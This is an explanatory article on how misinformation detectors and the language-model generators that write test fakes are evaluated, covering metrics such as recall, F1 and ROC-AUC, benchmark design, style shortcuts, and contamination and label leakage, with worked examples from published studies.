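# Evaluating misinformation generators as well as detectors

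## Misinformation generators, detectors and the usual ways of testing them

A misinformation detector is a program that estimates whether a piece of content, usually a news article or a short claim, is true. Researchers test it by running it on articles whose truth they already know and counting its mistakes. In older tests, people wrote those articles. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write thousands of false articles on almost any topic, and many recent tests use their output. These tests involve two systems, a generator that writes the false articles and a detector that tries to catch them, but researchers usually score only the detector.

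### Misinformation, generators and two kinds of detector

Misinformation and disinformation have no universally accepted definitions, according to a United Nations policy brief, which distinguishes them by intent. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* defines misinformation narrowly as false information that people share without meaning harm, and disinformation as false information that they knowingly share to cause harm. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses misinformation for anything false or misleading, regardless of intent, and disinformation for the part of it that someone spreads in order to deceive. The broad sense suits the testing of detectors best, since a program that has only the text of an article cannot tell whether the writer was lying or mistaken. Technical papers often use "fake news" instead,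 mostly to mean a false story in the format of a news article. The Council of Europe avoids that term as inadequate and politicised.

A generator is a system, today usually a language model, that produces misinformation for a test or a real attack. It may invent a whole story or produce a mixed-truth article, which places a false claim among accurate ones.

"Detector" can mean two different tools. A veracity detector judges whether content is true or false, while an authorship detector judges whether a machine wrote it, regardless of whether it is true. A review published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019), of a paper on machine-written news, gives the example of an automatic summary that accurately reports a basketball game. An authorship detector would be right to flag this summary, but a veracity detector would be wrong to. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found in *The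 Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* that a single classifier design could spot one machine-written sentence inside a human-written article with high accuracy, but could separate true machine-written sentences from false ones only 71 percent of the time. In writing about misinformation, "detector" on its own normally means a veracity detector.

### How detectors work

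The oldest kind of detector is the trained text classifier. Its developers collect articles labelled "true" or "false" and adjust the program until its outputs match the labels. Early versions used features chosen by hand, such as vocabulary and sentiment. Later ones start from a pretrained language model of modest size, such as BERT or DeBERTa, and train it further on the labelled articles, which is called fine-tuning. These classifiers are fast and need little computing power, but they learn whatever separates articles with different labels, which may be style or topic.

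A prompted language model needs no such training. The user gives a general-purpose model the article and asks whether it is real or fake, and the model answers based on what it learned in its original training and on cues in the text. Some models write out their reasoning before answering. Events after the model's training data ends are a problem for this approach, because the model has nothing to check the story against.

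Retrieval is one remedy. A retrieval-based detector uses the article or claim as a search query, fetches related documents from the web or a news archive, and passes them as evidence to a trained classifier or a prompted model. *RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, fetches the three most similar passages from an archive of about 811,000 news articles. More elaborate systems, which Wei and colleagues call agentic, break a story into claims and search for each of them over several steps. The evidence will not help if the archive holds nothing relevant or contains planted falsehoods.

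### The standard measures

Suppose a researcher runs a detector on 100 true articles and 100 false ones, and a generator wrote all the false ones. The results might look like this:

| | Detector flags it as false | Detector passes it as true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False articles | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| True articles | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Nearly all the usual scores come from these four counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
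|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of false articles that the detector flags | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| Evasion rate | Share of generated false articles that the detector misses | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| False alarm rate | Share of true articles that the detector wrongly flags | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Precision | Share of flagged articles that really are false | 90 / (90 + 30) | 75% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) | 81.8% |
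| Accuracy | Share of all articles that the detector gets right | (90 + 70) / 200 | 80% |

When every false article comes from the generator, as here, the evasion rate is 100 percent minus recall. Papers about attacks on detectors often report it as the "attack success rate". The false alarm rate is also called the "false positive rate".

Recall means little without the false alarm rate. A program that flags every article has a recall of 100 percent and an evasion rate of zero, but it is useless. F1 offers only limited protection against this problem. On the same 200 articles, this program has a precision of 50 percent and therefore an F1 of 67 percent.

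F1 also depends on which class the researcher is looking for. The 81.8 percent above is the F1 for false articles. For true articles, precision is 70 out of 80 and recall is 70 out of 100, which gives an F1 of 77.8 percent. The average over the two classes, about 79.8 percent here, is the macro-F1. Careful papers report the F1 for each class. *Verify as You Go* (2026), which describes a retrieval-based browser extension, gives an F1 of 0.85 for real claims and 0.83 for fake ones on a set of claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

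Macro-F1 matters most when one class is much larger than the others. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to label 4,392 claims about recent news as real, fake or ambiguous. One version of the test gave them only evidence from at least three days before the event, so the correct answer was "ambiguous" for 3,698 of the claims. A program that always answered "ambiguous" would reach 84.2 percent accuracy, while the best of the 18 models in the main comparison reached 82.8 percent. On macro-F1, the same program would score about 30 percent, while the best model scored 64 percent.

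The remaining standard measure is ROC-AUC. Many detectors give each article a suspicion score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an article is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more false articles but also raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots recall against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen false article a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting half. Guessing yields 50 percent and perfect ranking yields 100 percent.

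The evasion rate, by contrast, depends on the threshold. Ma and colleagues count a false article as a successful attack when the detector gives it a probability above 0.5 of being real, and a different cut-off would give a different count. They compare detectors by ROC-AUC, running each one with and without retrieval. Without retrieval, three small prompted models scored between 42 and 56 percent, which is roughly guessing or worse, and DeBERTa classifiers with ordinary training scored 57 to 59. Retrieval helped in all six cases, by 4 to 26 points, and the best result was 71. The prompted models had only about four billion parameters each, so the comparison does not show how large models would perform, and it uses only one dataset.

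### What a benchmark looks like

A benchmark is a fixed collection of labelled items with an agreed scoring method, so that different teams can compare their detectors. Two older benchmarks appear often in the literature. LIAR, from 2017, contains short statements by politicians, each with one of six labels from "true" to "pants on fire". The Kaggle Fake-News dataset contains headlines and articles from around the 2016 US presidential election, each with one of two labels. Flores and Hao (2022), in *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*, fine-tuned BERT classifiers on both. Accuracy was 98.8 percent on Kaggle, 57.5 percent on a two-label version of LIAR and 29.4 percent on LIAR with its original six labels.

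The classifier is much the same in each case, so most of the gap between 98.8 and 57.5 must come from the data. The high figure also doesn't mean that the Kaggle classifier could check facts. Flores and Hao ran a script that negated sentences in the test articles, changing "is" to "is not" and vice versa. Even with an imperfect script, a detector that responded to content should often have changed its label, but the Kaggle classifier did so for 0.3 percent of the articles.

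Newer benchmarks use language models to write the items. For LiveFact, Xu and colleagues collected 737 news events from November 2025 and about 25,000 pieces of dated evidence. An OpenAI model wrote real, fake and ambiguous claims about each event, in nearly equal numbers, and human annotators checked the claims against the evidence. The results table gives each detector twelve scores: accuracy and macro-F1 at three points in time, under two ways of setting the correct answer. With evidence up to three days after the event, the best accuracy was 82 percent.

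*Many Ways to Be Fake* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2026) presents ManyFake, a benchmark of 6,798 machine-written articles that start from claims on the fact-checking site Snopes and are sorted by the kind of falsehood they contain. The detectors tested are prompted language models. In one half of the set, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, using a moderate amount of reasoning, flagged 94.7 percent of the stories that expand on a false statement but only 66.0 percent of those that slightly misrepresent a claim. The older GPT-4o flagged 29.2 and 1.6 percent, respectively. Reporting by category is a strength of the benchmark, because a single average would have hidden this spread.

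ManyFake has no true articles in it, though. Wang and colleagues call their score accuracy, but when every item is fake, accuracy and recall are the same thing, and there is no false alarm rate to set beside it. A program that flags everything would score 100 percent. This makes some of the findings hard to interpret. Gemini 3 Flash caught more articles in all six categories when it had more room to reason. That could mean it got better at telling false from true, or it could mean it flagged more of everything, and without true articles nobody can say which. (GPT-5.1, under a similar change, caught fewer articles in three of the six.)

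### Grover, an early generator and detector

The language model Grover is old now, but it set the pattern for much of the work that followed. Before it, most work on automatic detection dealt with human-written falsehoods and relied on stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, on the theory that people write differently when they lie. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover to study machine-written propaganda before it became common. The model was trained on 120 gigabytes of news from 5,000 news sites. Given a headline, date and publication name, it wrote an article to match. The largest of its three versions had 1.5 billion parameters, the same size as OpenAI's GPT-2 and tiny by present standards.

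The same model also served as a detector. Zellers and colleagues added a final layer that sorted articles into two classes, trained it on 5,000 Grover articles and 5,000 human-written ones, and tested it on 8,000 more. Grover identified its own articles with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for the best other detector. The team used this result to argue for releasing the generator.

The two classes were "human" and "machine", so Grover was an authorship detector, despite the paper's title. This was the main objection in the NeurIPS review, which is the source of the basketball summary. Zellers and colleagues themselves note that machines also write truthful news from templates, and that their own detectors rely on patterns in the wording rather than evidence.

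The Grover experiments tested detectors in two ways. In the unpaired form, the detector classified each article by itself. In the paired form, it received a human-written and a machine-written article with the same headline and date, and only had to score the machine-written one higher, which is close to what ROC-AUC measures. The paired form was easier because ranking two articles correctly is less demanding than putting a threshold in the right place. The largest Grover scored 98.8 percent on the paired form and 91.6 percent on the unpaired form.

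The Grover study also varied the size of the generator. BERT-Large, one of the rival detectors, kept the same design throughout, but its unpaired accuracy fell from 93.7 percent against articles from the smallest Grover to 78.9 percent against the middle one and 68.0 percent against the largest.

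## Why a detector's score cannot be read without knowing the generator

A detector's score depends on the articles in the test. When a language model writes the false ones, the generator determines which topics they cover, what kind of falsehood they contain, how well they read, and whether they are false at all. A high or low score may therefore be due to the generator rather than the detector. If recall goes up after both systems have changed, the detector may have improved, or the generator may have started to write articles that are easier to catch, and recall alone is not enough to tell which.

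This is the argument for two-sided evaluation, in which researchers score the detector and also check whether the generated articles are actually false, whether they are well written, whether they deceive readers and how much they vary. In a one-sided evaluation, researchers score only the detector.

### Recall as a weighted sum

Suppose the false articles in a test fall into several kinds, such as wholly invented stories and true stories with one altered detail. Then recall over the whole test is

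R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ... + wn·rn

Here R is overall recall and n is the number of kinds. Each w is the share of the false articles in one kind, so the w's add up to 1. Each r is the detector's recall on that kind alone. The formula is only arithmetic, so it holds for any way of sorting the articles that puts each one in exactly one kind.

The generator or the researchers who run it determine the proportion of each kind of story in a test, and those proportions can greatly affect a detector's recall. In one half of ManyFake, Gemini 3 Flash caught 94.7 percent of expanded false statements and 66.0 percent of slight misrepresentations. At those rates, its recall would be about 89 percent on a test with four expanded false statements for every slight misrepresentation. If the proportions were swapped, the same detector's recall would be about 72 percent.

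The mix can even decide which of two detectors looks better. In the same half, GPT-4o's 29.2 percent on expanded false statements beats the 10.4 percent that Wang and colleagues report for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, but on slight misrepresentations Gemma is ahead, with 6.6 percent against 1.6. In a test made up of these two kinds, GPT-4o would come first if expanded false statements were more than about 21 percent of the articles, and Gemma would come first if they were less. (Both are poor detectors here.)

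A detector's recall on a given kind of falsehood also depends on the generator. The two halves of ManyFake contain the same kinds of falsehood, but their articles went through different revision procedures, and Gemini 3 Flash's recall on slight misrepresentations was 66.0 percent in one half and 60.7 percent in the other. The effect was much larger for BERT-Large, whose accuracy fell against larger versions of Grover, though the task there was authorship detection.

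Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades. They call recall "sensitivity", meaning the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly identifies. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* credits Ransohoff and Feinstein with first describing, in 1978, how a study with too narrow a range of patients can misrepresent a test's performance in practice. One reason, as *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* points out, is that the severity of a disease affects how often a test finds it. A crude fabrication is a bit like an advanced case. The comparison understates the difficulty, though, because a generator, unlike a disease, may well change whenever the detector is retrained.

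### What a change in recall can mean

The table lists the main explanations for a change in recall and the further evidence that would support each one.

| Recall | Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | The detector got better at telling false from true | Recall also rises on a fixed set of articles, with no more false alarms |
| Rises | The detector flags more of everything | The false alarm rate rises too |
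| Rises | The generator became repetitive | The articles resemble each other more, and recall on older articles stays put |
| Rises | The generator became clumsy | Readers find the articles badly written or easy to see through |
| Falls | The fakes deceive better | Fact-checkers confirm that the articles are false, and more readers believe them |
| Falls | Many of the articles are no longer false | Fact-checkers find true articles with the label "false" |
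| Falls | The generator moved to a kind of falsehood that the detector always missed | Recall on each kind stays the same, but the shares change |
| Falls | The detector got worse | Recall falls on a fixed set of articles |

Several of these can happen at once and can cancel out, so a detector that is improving may show a flat score over many rounds if the generator is improving too.

A misinformation generator can produce articles that are not false. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had four language models write misleading narratives about recent events. One of the four, GPT-4o-mini, also served as the judge and kept only the narratives that looked credible and worth sharing, which were 8,201 out of 10,794. Two annotators then examined 150 of the accepted narratives and classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, 8 as misleading and none as verifiably false. The annotators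 often disagreed about whether a narrative was true or merely unverifiable, but they agreed completely on which ones were a problem.

In the same experiment, three language models rated the generated narratives only 0.4 to 0.6 points less credible than genuine information on a seven-point scale. For false claims from fact-checking archives, the gap was above 2 points for both models that rated the two collections. Given the audit, much of this difference may have arisen because the models gave high ratings to generated statements that were true. Without the audit, the difference would look like good evidence that language models are much worse at spotting machine-written misinformation. Kanaan and colleagues therefore treat the result as a difference between two collections of text, and they built a separate set of explicitly false notices for their later experiments. The audit covered less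 than 2 percent of the accepted narratives, so a check of this kind need not take much work.

### A worked example

Repetition is harder to notice than mislabelling, because each article can be false and well written on its own. In a hypothetical experiment, a generator and a detector train against each other for five rounds. In each round, the generator writes 1,000 false articles, the detector trains on some of them, and the researchers measure its recall on the rest.

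In the first round the articles are varied, and the detector catches 70 percent of them. In the second, the generator starts using a template, such as an unnamed official at a named agency warning of a recall of some household product. The detector misses these stories more often than others, so training leads the generator to write more of them. Meanwhile, the detector learns to recognise the template from the growing number of examples, and by the fifth round the generator writes only stories of this kind.

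| Round | Share of articles that use the template | Recall on template articles | Recall on all other articles | Recall on this round's articles | Recall on the first round's articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | – | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 70% | 68% | 70% |
| 3 | 50% | 80% | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% | 70% | 86% | 70% |
| 5 | 100% | 95% | – | 95% | 70% |

The fifth column is the weighted sum. In round 4, for instance, it is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86. Researchers who reported only this column would show recall rising from 70 to 95 percent and would probably conclude that the training had worked. But the last column shows that each round's detector still catches 70 percent of the articles from round 1, so in five rounds the detector has learned only to recognise one template.

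*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) describes a generator and a detector that train against each other on hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce unintentionally. After a single round, the updated generator's output quickly saturates and gives the detector little more to learn from. The paper's remedy is to keep updating the generator over further rounds, so that its output gets harder as the detector improves. A high score against a generator that has stopped changing could simply mean that the detector has learned all it can from that generator.

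### LLM-GAN and the complaint about it

*A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection* (Tian, Ho and Chen, 2025) criticizes the work on LLM-GAN, an earlier system, for concentrating on the detector's performance and neglecting to evaluate the generator.

The system in *LLM-GAN* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo as both generator and detector. It is named after generative adversarial networks, in which a generator and a detector improve by competing. The generator takes one of 6,739 real news items collected from the Chinese site Sina News, turns it into a fake, and explains what it did. The detector then gives a verdict and its reasons. If the verdict is right, the generator uses those reasons to revise its strategies. If it is wrong, the detector uses the generator's explanation to revise its own. In a second stage, the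 detector works through its mistakes on labelled training data.

The complaint is factually correct. Wang, Gu and colleagues report the detector's accuracy and F1, and they have GPT-4o grade the detector's explanations on nine qualities. They describe the generated news as highly deceptive, but they do not report how many of the items are false, how varied they are, whether any reader believed them, or even how often they evaded detection.

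The omission does not invalidate the detector's scores, however, because the test articles came from two existing datasets, the Chinese Weibo21 and the English GossipCop. LLM-GAN's generator wrote none of them, so it could not have raised the scores by becoming repetitive or clumsy. The detector reached a macro-F1 of 0.804 on Weibo21 and 0.823 on GossipCop, against 0.784 and 0.790 for the best rival.

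We can't tell why a detector's score improved without looking at what the generator wrote. Wang, Gu and colleagues found that their detector did better on Weibo21 when they fed more real news items into its competition with the generator, and they attribute the gain to the detector learning how people fake news. That may be right, but some of the supposed fakes may have been accurate rewrites, in which case the detector was sometimes "corrected" for accepting a true story. The gain may instead have come from a small number of useful examples, or from exposure to more news of any sort.

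Tian and colleagues also go too far when they conclude that LLM-GAN adapts poorly to evolving fake news because its generator was not evaluated. An unevaluated generator might still be excellent. They have a rival system to promote, although they do evaluate its generator against several detectors and with human judges, but not for diversity.

Evaluating both the generator and the detector has not become standard in later work. RADAR, the retrieval-based system of Ma and colleagues, trains a generator and a detector against each other for five rounds but reports only the detector's ROC-AUC, leaving human assessment of the generated articles to future work. Unlike the invented experiment, it also tests the detector on a published dataset and on articles from GPT-5.3 Instant, an OpenAI model that took no part in the training. With retrieval, the detector scored 74 to 76 percent on the published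 dataset and 69 to 70 percent on the GPT-5.3 Instant articles, ahead of conventionally trained versions on both. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come only from familiarity with one generator's patterns. However, these scores provide little evidence about whether RADAR's own generator improved.

### Two objections

A newsroom that only wants to catch falsehoods still needs to know about the generator behind a benchmark, because the falsehoods that reach the newsroom come in their own proportions. It needs R calculated with its own w's, but the benchmark gives R calculated with the generator's.

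If the researchers have sorted the generated articles by kind and reported recall for each, the newsroom can recalculate overall recall using its own proportions. Suppose that 90 percent of the false stories it receives slightly misrepresent a real claim and 10 percent expand on an outright falsehood. Based on the ManyFake figures, Gemini 3 Flash would catch about 69 percent of them, compared with 78.5 percent for an equal mix of all six kinds in the same half of the benchmark. This estimate is rough because real articles may be easier or harder to detect than generated ones of the same kind. The newsroom can't make even a rough correction if nobody has examined the generated articles.

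The objection is stronger when the generator supplies only training data. If a detector does well on an independent and relevant test, its users have little reason to care what it was trained on. This defence applies to the LLM-GAN detector's scores on Weibo21 and GossipCop, but not to the LLM-GAN generator.

The evasion rate is an ambiguous measure of a generator, even though a better generator should evade detection more often. Wei and colleagues note that most studies of attacks use this kind of success rate as their main measure. When the generator has written all the false articles, the evasion rate is one minus the detector's recall, so it has every ambiguity in the table of readings. If a true article is mislabelled as false and the detector correctly passes it, that counts as a success for the generator. A thousand versions of one evasive story score as well as a thousand different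 stories. The rate also depends on the detector. The same ManyFake misrepresentations that nearly always get past GPT-4o mostly fail against Gemini 3 Flash.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that two attack success rates from security tests of AI systems can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the underlying quantities to be comparable. Their example of a failure is a hypothetical medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to measure what it is supposed to measure. Evasion rates can fail the first condition when two generators face different detectors, and the second when some of the "false" articles are true.

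Evading a detector is also different from deceiving a reader. *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (2024) includes results for fake stories that people wrote with the help of language models and also revised by hand. Human judges labelled 38.5 percent of these correctly, GPT-4o 76.9 percent and Gemini 84.6 percent. The stories were fairly weak at evading either model, yet they fooled people more often than not. (The three figures equal 5, 10 and 11 thirteenths, so there may have been as few as 13 stories.) People and machines also differ in how well they detect generated text. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) cites a finding by Ippolito and colleagues that machines detect such text most easily in the cases where people are fooled, and argues that a full evaluation needs both human and automatic measures. Evasion and deception can also conflict, since Wei and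 colleagues point out that aggressive rewriting may help an article evade a detector while making it less credible.

Evasion rates can still show which of two generators is harder for a given detector to catch. The comparison is valid if both generators start from the same claims and face the same unchanging detector, and if someone has confirmed that their articles are false and reasonably varied.

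## Choosing the true and false articles for a test

The false alarm rate depends on the true articles in a test, just as recall depends on the false ones. Many tests combine true articles by journalists with false articles by a language model. This is convenient, but it allows a detector to score well by recognising machine writing and ignoring the facts.

### The four-cell design

The solution is to vary truth and authorship separately. *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (Su, Cardie and Nakov, 2023) uses four groups of articles: human-written true, human-written false, machine-written true and machine-written false. The machine-written true articles are paraphrases of genuine news. This group also matters in practice because news agencies now use language models to draft or polish accurate reports.

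Su, Cardie and Nakov took human-written articles from GossipCop, a collection of celebrity news, and had ChatGPT paraphrase true ones and write new false ones. They trained classifiers on different mixtures of these articles and measured accuracy in each cell. The table compares two versions of one classifier, RoBERTa-large, with a hypothetical detector that flags all machine-written text. The last three rows are calculated from the first four, assuming that each test has equal numbers of true and false articles and splits each half equally among the cells it includes.

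| | Imaginary detector that flags all machine-written text | RoBERTa trained on human-written true and machine-written false articles | RoBERTa trained on human-written articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written true articles passed | 100% | 97.6% | 83.7% |
| Human-written false articles flagged | 0% | 12.1% | 77.9% |
| Machine-written true articles passed | 0% | 19.8% | 79.9% |
| Machine-written false articles flagged | 100% | 99.8% | 85.4% |
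| Accuracy on human-written true and machine-written false articles | 100% | 98.7% | 84.6% |
| Accuracy without machine-written true articles | 75% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| Accuracy on all four cells | 50% | 57.3% | 81.7% |

The usual two-cell test ranks the RoBERTa versions in the wrong order. The version that relies on machine style scores 14 points higher on that test but 24 points lower on all four cells. As Su, Cardie and Nakov point out, this version still passes more machine-written true articles than machine-written false ones, so it must have learned a little about truth as well as authorship.

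A test needs machine-written true articles as well as human-written false ones. *Detecting Fake News in the Era of Language Models* (2025) sorts news into three classes: real, human-written fake and machine-written fake. In a test with only these classes, the imaginary detector's recall drops to 50 percent, but its false alarm rate stays at zero because none of the true articles are machine-written. The style-reliant RoBERTa has a false alarm rate of about 2 percent when all the true articles are human-written and about 41 percent when half of them are machine paraphrases.

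### Style as a shortcut

Researchers doubted that style could reveal whether an article was true even before ChatGPT. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which stylistic features separated hyperpartisan from mainstream articles with an F1 of 0.78, but fake from real news with an F1 of only 0.46. In 2019, Schuster and colleagues gave a reason to expect style to be even less useful for machine-written text. A language model's style, unlike a human liar's, stays much the same whether its claims are true or false. They altered New York Times articles by adding and removing negations and trained a Grover classifier to find the altered ones. Its accuracy was 53 percent with two changes per article, barely better than guessing, and 65 percent with six or ten.

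Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained ten classifiers on human-written true and false articles and machine-written false ones, but no machine-written true ones. On celebrity news, the classifiers detected at least 97.9 percent of the machine-written false articles, but only 56 to 78 percent of the human-written ones. They labeled only 24 to 58 percent of ChatGPT's paraphrases of true articles as true. After the team added such paraphrases to the training data, the classifiers labeled 89 to 95 percent of them as true, and detection of human-written false articles rose by 6 to 13 percentage points.

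Much of the bias against machine-written text probably came from the training data, in which every machine-written article was false. Su, Cardie and Nakov also trained RoBERTa on machine-written true articles and human-written false ones. That version flagged only 4.4 percent of machine-written false articles and passed only 29 percent of human-written true ones, so it had learned to treat machine style as a sign of truth. A smaller bias remained when classifiers were trained only on human-written articles, with eight of the ten still catching machine-written fakes more often than human-written ones.

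These results are dated, because the 2019 study used Grover, the 2023 studies used an early ChatGPT, and all three tested small trained classifiers. Newer work finds that the shortcut persists, but that its size varies greatly between datasets. *Cross-LLM Paraphrase Laundering* (2026) compares seven detectors under two conditions. In both, the false articles have gone through a chain of language models. The true articles are untouched human writing in the first condition and have gone through the same chain in the second. Between the first condition and the second, ROC-AUC fell from about 99 percent to about 62 percent on the WELFake dataset. The drop was mild on IFND and close to zero on GossipCop. An evaluator therefore has to run the comparison to find out whether a dataset has the problem.

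Ali, Wang and colleagues (2025) built all four cells in *Detection of Human and Machine-Authored Fake News in Urdu* by having GPT-4o paraphrase the items in four Urdu datasets. Their standard classifier mostly did worse on the machine-written cells. This doesn't really conflict with the 2023 finding, though it looks like the reverse, because their classifier had to judge whether a human or a machine wrote each item as well as whether it was true.

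The Urdu study also found a shortcut that the four-cell design does not remove. In one dataset of headlines, the false items averaged about 59 words and the true ones about 19, not counting very common words. GPT-4o's paraphrases kept the difference. A detector trained on these headlines labeled as false nearly all the full-length articles in two other datasets. Ali and colleagues think it had learned to use length as evidence.

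A paraphrase of a true article may not be true. Ali and colleagues looked for large changes in length among the 10,083 paraphrases in that headline dataset and found 712 problem cases. GPT-4o had added information in 403 of them, had not paraphrased anything in 209, and had begun with a chatty preface in 100. They generated these items again and had people check every machine-written true item against its original. The "human-written" label can also be wrong, since people may have used language models to write recent articles. Macko, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) study how much machine-written text existing disinformation datasets contain and how it is divided between the true and false classes.

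### PolitiFact and Snopes over time

Fact-checking sites are a popular source of test items because they supply both claims and verdicts. Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, collected 9,244 items from PolitiFact (June 2015 to August 2024) and 3,212 from Snopes (January 2016 to October 2024). They asked language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, to rate how plausible each item was, and calculated ROC-AUC for each year.

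The two sites showed opposite trends. On Snopes, GPT-4o without search was nearly perfect on older items but clearly worse on items from around and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Adding Google search results made its scores nearly perfect again. On PolitiFact, the models did better on recent claims than on old ones, even without search. With one wording of the question, GPT-4o's ROC-AUC was 77.5 percent on claims from 2015 to 2018 and 81.5 percent on claims from 2021 to 2024. The improvement continued into 2024, after the models' cutoffs.

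Memory can't explain success on claims newer than the training data, so the claims themselves had probably become easier. Chen and colleagues checked this with RoBERTa, which contains far less knowledge about the world. Its ROC-AUC was 68.0 percent when they trained it on 2015 claims and tested it on 2016 claims, and 76.5 percent when they used 2022 claims for training and claims from 2023 and 2024 for testing. The trend remained when they hid the speaker, hid the date or paraphrased the claims.

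GPT-4o's plausibility ratings for true claims stayed fairly stable over the years, while its ratings for false claims fell. One reason is that PolitiFact's "false" rating became more common relative to its milder "barely true". Claims with either rating also became less plausible. After reading examples, Chen and colleagues concluded that refuting older false claims often required research in public records, while recent ones are more sensational and call mainly for common sense. An unchanged detector could therefore score higher on newer PolitiFact claims than on older ones.

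### Contamination and label leakage

Contamination means that a model's training data included test items or closely related information. The model may then identify a false claim from memorized data instead of working out that it is false. Claims from fact-checking sites carry a high risk of this because they are usually popular and many websites repeat them.

Label leakage, by contrast, happens during the test. A detector with retrieval searches for a claim, finds the fact-checker's published verdict and copies it. This may be good behaviour for a tool that helps readers, but the test then doesn't measure how the detector would handle a claim that nobody has checked yet.

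Chen and colleagues suspect both contamination and leakage on Snopes. Contamination would explain the near-perfect scores on old items, and leakage could explain why search restored near-perfect scores on new ones. The scores alone do not prove leakage, since search would also help a model that reads good evidence and reasons well.

True articles can leak as well, because a search may return the original story. Chen and colleagues guarded against this in a later experiment, in which a language model rewrote NBC News stories to make them false. They removed the original stories from their news archive and excluded everything from NBC News from the search results. They kept other outlets' coverage of the same events, since comparing reports is a legitimate way to check a story.

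Xu and Yan (2025), in *TripleFact*, measured how much contamination can raise a score. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on material related to their own test. Articles on similar themes made little difference. When the material included the test items and their correct labels, the model's score rose from 0.62 to as much as 0.85 on recent claims from the web, and from 0.40 to as much as 0.52 on news stories the researchers had written by hand. Because the contamination was deliberate, these results show how much it could raise a published score, but not how often this happens.

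Xu and Yan also tested for memorised associations by replacing real names with invented ones in an updated version of LIAR, the collection of politicians' statements. Across 17 models, accuracy changed by between −9.8 and +3.1 points. Names seem to have played a limited part in these results, although a model could still have remembered the rest of a claim. In *SSA* (2025), Xu, Yan and others followed up with a method for auditing contamination.

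### Testing on events after the training cutoff

Xu and Yan argue that tests should use claims that are new at the time of the test. Older benchmarks are public, and language models train on large amounts of web text, so the usual separation between training and test data no longer holds. Developers of closed models also rarely publish their training data, which makes overlap hard to rule out. False news also changes quickly, so a model trained on data up to 2021 may do well on old claims it has memorized but badly on claims from 2023.

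One procedure is to collect claims as they appear, have each model judge them using web search, and wait several days for fact-checkers to agree on the answers. If no verdict exists when the model answers, the model can't have memorised it (contamination) or find it online (leakage). Xu and Yan ran such a test for a week, using claims based on trending topics on the social network X. Accuracy ranged from 36 percent for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, to 88 percent for OpenAI's o1-preview.

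There are good reasons to use new claims, but a recent date does not guarantee that a test is uncontaminated. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) reports strong signs of contamination in some claims whose fact-checks appeared after the models' cutoffs. Many of these claims concern historical events or established policies, so the models had probably seen the relevant facts in training. The stated cutoff may also be wrong. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) points out that developers may continue training a model on newer sources after that date. New claims can also be easy, as the PolitiFact results show.

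New events also make true articles harder to recognise. In Chen and colleagues' test on NBC News stories from March 2024, detectors without retrieval gave the true stories an average plausibility of 7.8 out of 10, with some scoring as low as 3.3, while detectors with retrieval gave an average of 9.3. A detector without retrieval may therefore raise more false alarms on recent news than on older news, and an evaluator who took the true articles from an old archive would miss these extra false alarms.

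The supply of labels also limits these tests. Xu and Yan acknowledge that fact-checkers may take longer to agree about emerging claims, and many claims never receive a fact-check. LiveFact avoids the wait by generating claims from collected evidence, and Xu and colleagues update it every month. However, scores from different months are hard to compare because they come from different items. A private benchmark, whose owners publish results but keep the items secret, can reuse the same items for longer, but outsiders can't inspect its labels.

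### What an evaluator should record

These problems are much easier to spot when the evaluator records the articles' dates, sources, topics and languages, and the balance between true and false ones.

The relevant dates are when each article appeared, when fact-checkers published a verdict, when the detector ran its searches, and when each model's training data ended. The same articles can be new to one model but not to another. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021 and GPT-4o's in October 2023, so a claim from 2022 would be new only to GPT-3.5. Some developers do not disclose when a model's training data ended, as Xu and Yan found with two DeepSeek models.

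Evaluators should list the sources of true and false articles separately, because a detector can learn the habits of particular outlets. In the largest Urdu dataset, the true headlines came from established outlets such as BBC Urdu and Dawn, while the false ones came from two other websites and from crowdsourcing. Bend the Truth, another Urdu dataset, is better designed because journalists rewrote true articles with false content while keeping the journalistic tone. For machine-written articles, evaluators should also record the model, the original article and the person or program that checked the result.

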